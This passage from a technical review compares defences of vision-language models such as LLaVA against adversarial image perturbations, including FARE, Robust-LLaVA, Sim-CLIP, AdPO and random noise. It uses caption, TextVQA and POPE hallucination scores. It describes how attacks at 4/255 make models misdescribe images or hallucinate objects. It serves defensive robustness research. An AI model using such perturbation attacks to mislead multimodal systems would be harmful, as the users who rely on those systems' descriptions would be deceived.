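FARE's fine-tuning is brief because longer training would move the features away from those the language model expects. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with encoders that other researchers had already trained on attacked images at very large scale, then trains LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them. With its largest encoder, the caption score on MSCOCO under attack at 4/255 was 76.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE. On clean images, FARE scored higher on both MSCOCO captions (117.3 to 110.4) and TextVQA (33.4% to 24.3%). The *Robust-LLaVA* encoders had gone through the ImageNet stage.

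*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, which has the same lead author, mainly uses an encoder without that stage, equal in size to CLIP. It also tests a further step, adversarial instruction tuning, which trains the language model and projector to answer questions correctly about attacked images while the encoder stays fixed. The comparison includes Sim-CLIP, another method that hardens CLIP without labels and keeps its features close to the originals. FARE and Sim-CLIP are both trained here against perturbations of up to 4/255.

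The last column of the table gives a range for the rise in the false-yes rate from POPE's random version to its adversarial version. This range follows from the F1 scores and is not in the study.

| Encoder and training | F1, random | F1, adversarial | Mean F1, all three versions | Implied rise in false "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.75 | 84.93 | 86.35 | 6–8 points |
| FARE | 78.56 | 75.41 | 77.06 | 7–11 points |
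| Sim-CLIP | 75.68 | 72.67 | 74.33 | 7–11 points |
| Large-scale robust encoder | 85.42 | 81.03 | 83.42 | 9–13 points |
| Same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 87.41 | 81.75 | 84.80 | 12–16 points |
| Same, with adversarial training in both stages | 86.49 | 80.78 | 83.78 | 12–16 points |

The study concludes that robustness training "improves semantic grounding rather than degrading it". This is true in comparison with FARE and Sim-CLIP. Adversarial instruction tuning also raised the mean F1 of a model that already had a robust encoder, from 83.42 to 84.80. But ordinary CLIP, the encoder most developers would be replacing, still has the highest score.

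The comparison with FARE and Sim-CLIP may not be entirely fair either. The study calls them plug-and-play baselines, which a developer adds to a finished model, but it also says all the encoders in its main comparison went through ordinary LLaVA training. If the language model adapted only to the new encoder, some of the nine-point gap between FARE and CLIP is due to missing adaptation rather than a worse encoder.

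The mean also hides where the best robust model falls short. On randomly chosen objects, it almost equals CLIP. On objects that often appear together with those in the picture, it is more than three points behind. The last column shows that more false "yes" answers must be responsible. The rise in the false-yes rate is

$$f_{\text{adv}} - f_{\text{rand}} = 2r\left(\frac{1}{F_{1,\text{adv}}} - \frac{1}{F_{1,\text{rand}}}\right)$$

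The value of $r$ lies between the limit set by the random score and 1, because $f$ cannot be negative. Anywhere in that range, the rise is at least 12 points for the robust model and at most 8 for ordinary CLIP. For example, if both models falsely reported 3% of the random objects, they would falsely report about 16% and 9% of the expected ones.

This robust model therefore seems more likely to report objects that fit the scene. Less detailed visual features could cause this by making the model rely more on its language prior. The encoder may also have learned from its training captions which objects occur together. Either way, a model can become harder to attack while relying more on what a scene usually contains.

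Adversarial instruction tuning seems to require starting from a robust encoder. When LLaVA was tuned this way with ordinary CLIP, its average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its score under the strongest attack was zero. Updating the robust encoder during this tuning lowered the caption score under that attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

### Adding detail back, or adding noise

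A developer could give the language model tokens from both a robust encoder and ordinary CLIP. This should recover some detail on clean photographs, but an attacker with white-box access could again target the CLIP tokens. The remaining protection would depend on how much the language model relied on each set of tokens. POPE scores on clean images don't measure that protection, so the developer would need to test the combined model with a new attack computed through both encoders.

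Random noise can also defend a model that keeps ordinary CLIP. The June 2026 study added noise to each image before LLaVA processed it. Caption and question-answering scores under attack rose from near zero to levels comparable to those of robust models, with little loss on clean images. The noise partly undoes the perturbation. The cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 without noise to 0.71 with strong noise. For the robust encoder with adversarial instruction tuning, it was already about 0.95.

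The defence still worked when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies, but according to the study, this result does not extend to an attacker who has full access and adapts completely to the defence.

### AdPO and preference training for robustness

*AdPO* (2025) adapts DPO, the preference method that developers also use against natural hallucination. The model describes a clean image and an attacked copy of it. The first description, $y_w$, becomes the preferred answer and the second, $y_l$, the rejected one, so no human labels are necessary. With $\pi$ for the model during training and $\pi_0$ for its original version, the first loss is

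$$\mathcal{L}_P = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x, q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x+\delta, q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x+\delta, q)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to give the good description of the clean image and less likely to give the bad description of the attacked one. It never requires a good description of the attacked image. The second loss does:

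$$\mathcal{L}_A = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x+\delta,\ q,\ y_{w,<t})$$

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_P + \lambda\mathcal{L}_A$, with $\lambda = 1$. *AdPO* is inconsistent about the effect of increasing $\lambda$. Its method description links a larger value to more robustness, as the formula suggests, but its ablation links it to better clean performance.

AdPO changes only the encoder's weights. To save computation, it trains the encoder in a small vision-language model with a 450-million-parameter language model, then transfers it to LLaVA-1.5. At a training budget of 4/255, AdPO scored 109.2 on clean MSCOCO captions and 47.8 under attack at 4/255, compared with 102.4 and 40.9 for FARE. The advantage was smaller on general questions about images. On TextVQA, AdPO was better on clean images (30.0% versus 27.6%) but slightly worse under attack at 4/255 (10.1% versus 10.9%).

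*AdPO* probably copied its scores for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE from *Robust CLIP*, since they match almost digit for digit. If *AdPO* used a weaker attack than *Robust CLIP* did, that difference accounts for part of AdPO's lead. The June 2026 study tested the AdPO and FARE encoders under a stronger attack, which uses several correct captions and attacks the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision. AdPO remained ahead of FARE, but both were similarly limited.

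*AdPO* also claims less hallucination than the other methods, but its main text gives no POPE scores to support this. One printed example uses a photograph of a tray with a sandwich and fries. Without an attack, LLaVA with TeCoA reported a motorcycle in front of a wooden fence, FARE described only "a table of food", and AdPO named the sandwich and fries. When the image was attacked, AdPO's description added a salad.

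### Hallucination under attack

*Robust CLIP* and the June 2026 study measure POPE scores on clean images, and their attack tests mostly use captions and general questions. A higher caption score under attack suggests a more accurate description, but it does not show whether the model invents fewer objects or just omits fewer.

Targeted success rates can miss hallucinations because they count only attacks that produce the attacker's exact sentence. In *Robust CLIP*, TeCoA at 4/255 has a rate of 0%, but attacks still caused the model to hallucinate objects. In one printed example, the model described the clean image as a black horse in the snow and the attacked image as a black dog. In another, a yellow train at a station became a yellow bus at a gas station.

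Malik and colleagues show a similar error with FARE. LLaVA's output for a clean photograph described a person on a bench in front of a sunset, but after an untargeted attack at 4/255 it described a black cat on a table. The output of their own model described a woman on a surfboard in the ocean both times. They chose these examples to show their method's strengths, so the examples do not indicate how often either encoder fails.

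The tests of SHIELD and VMA used POPE questions before and after an attack, but SHIELD does not change the encoder's weights, and the VMA test included only questions about objects present in the image. Testing whether adversarial training prevents induced object hallucination would require asking about absent objects on clean and attacked images, using both CLIP and a robust encoder, with a separate perturbation computed for each encoder.

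Caption scores allow a rough estimate of when the protection justifies the lower scores on clean images. In the June 2026 study, FARE lowered the average score across the MSCOCO and Flickr30k collections from 100.3 to 87.6 on clean images and raised it from 9.6 to 55.0 under a single attack at 4/255. FARE therefore improves the average over all images, clean and attacked, only if more than about 22% of them are under attack. For the large-scale robust encoder without adversarial instruction tuning, which scored 96.1 on clean images and 81.5 under attack, the threshold is about 6%. Even 6% would be a very high rate of attack in most ordinary uses, so a robust encoder is mainly justified in applications where one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.
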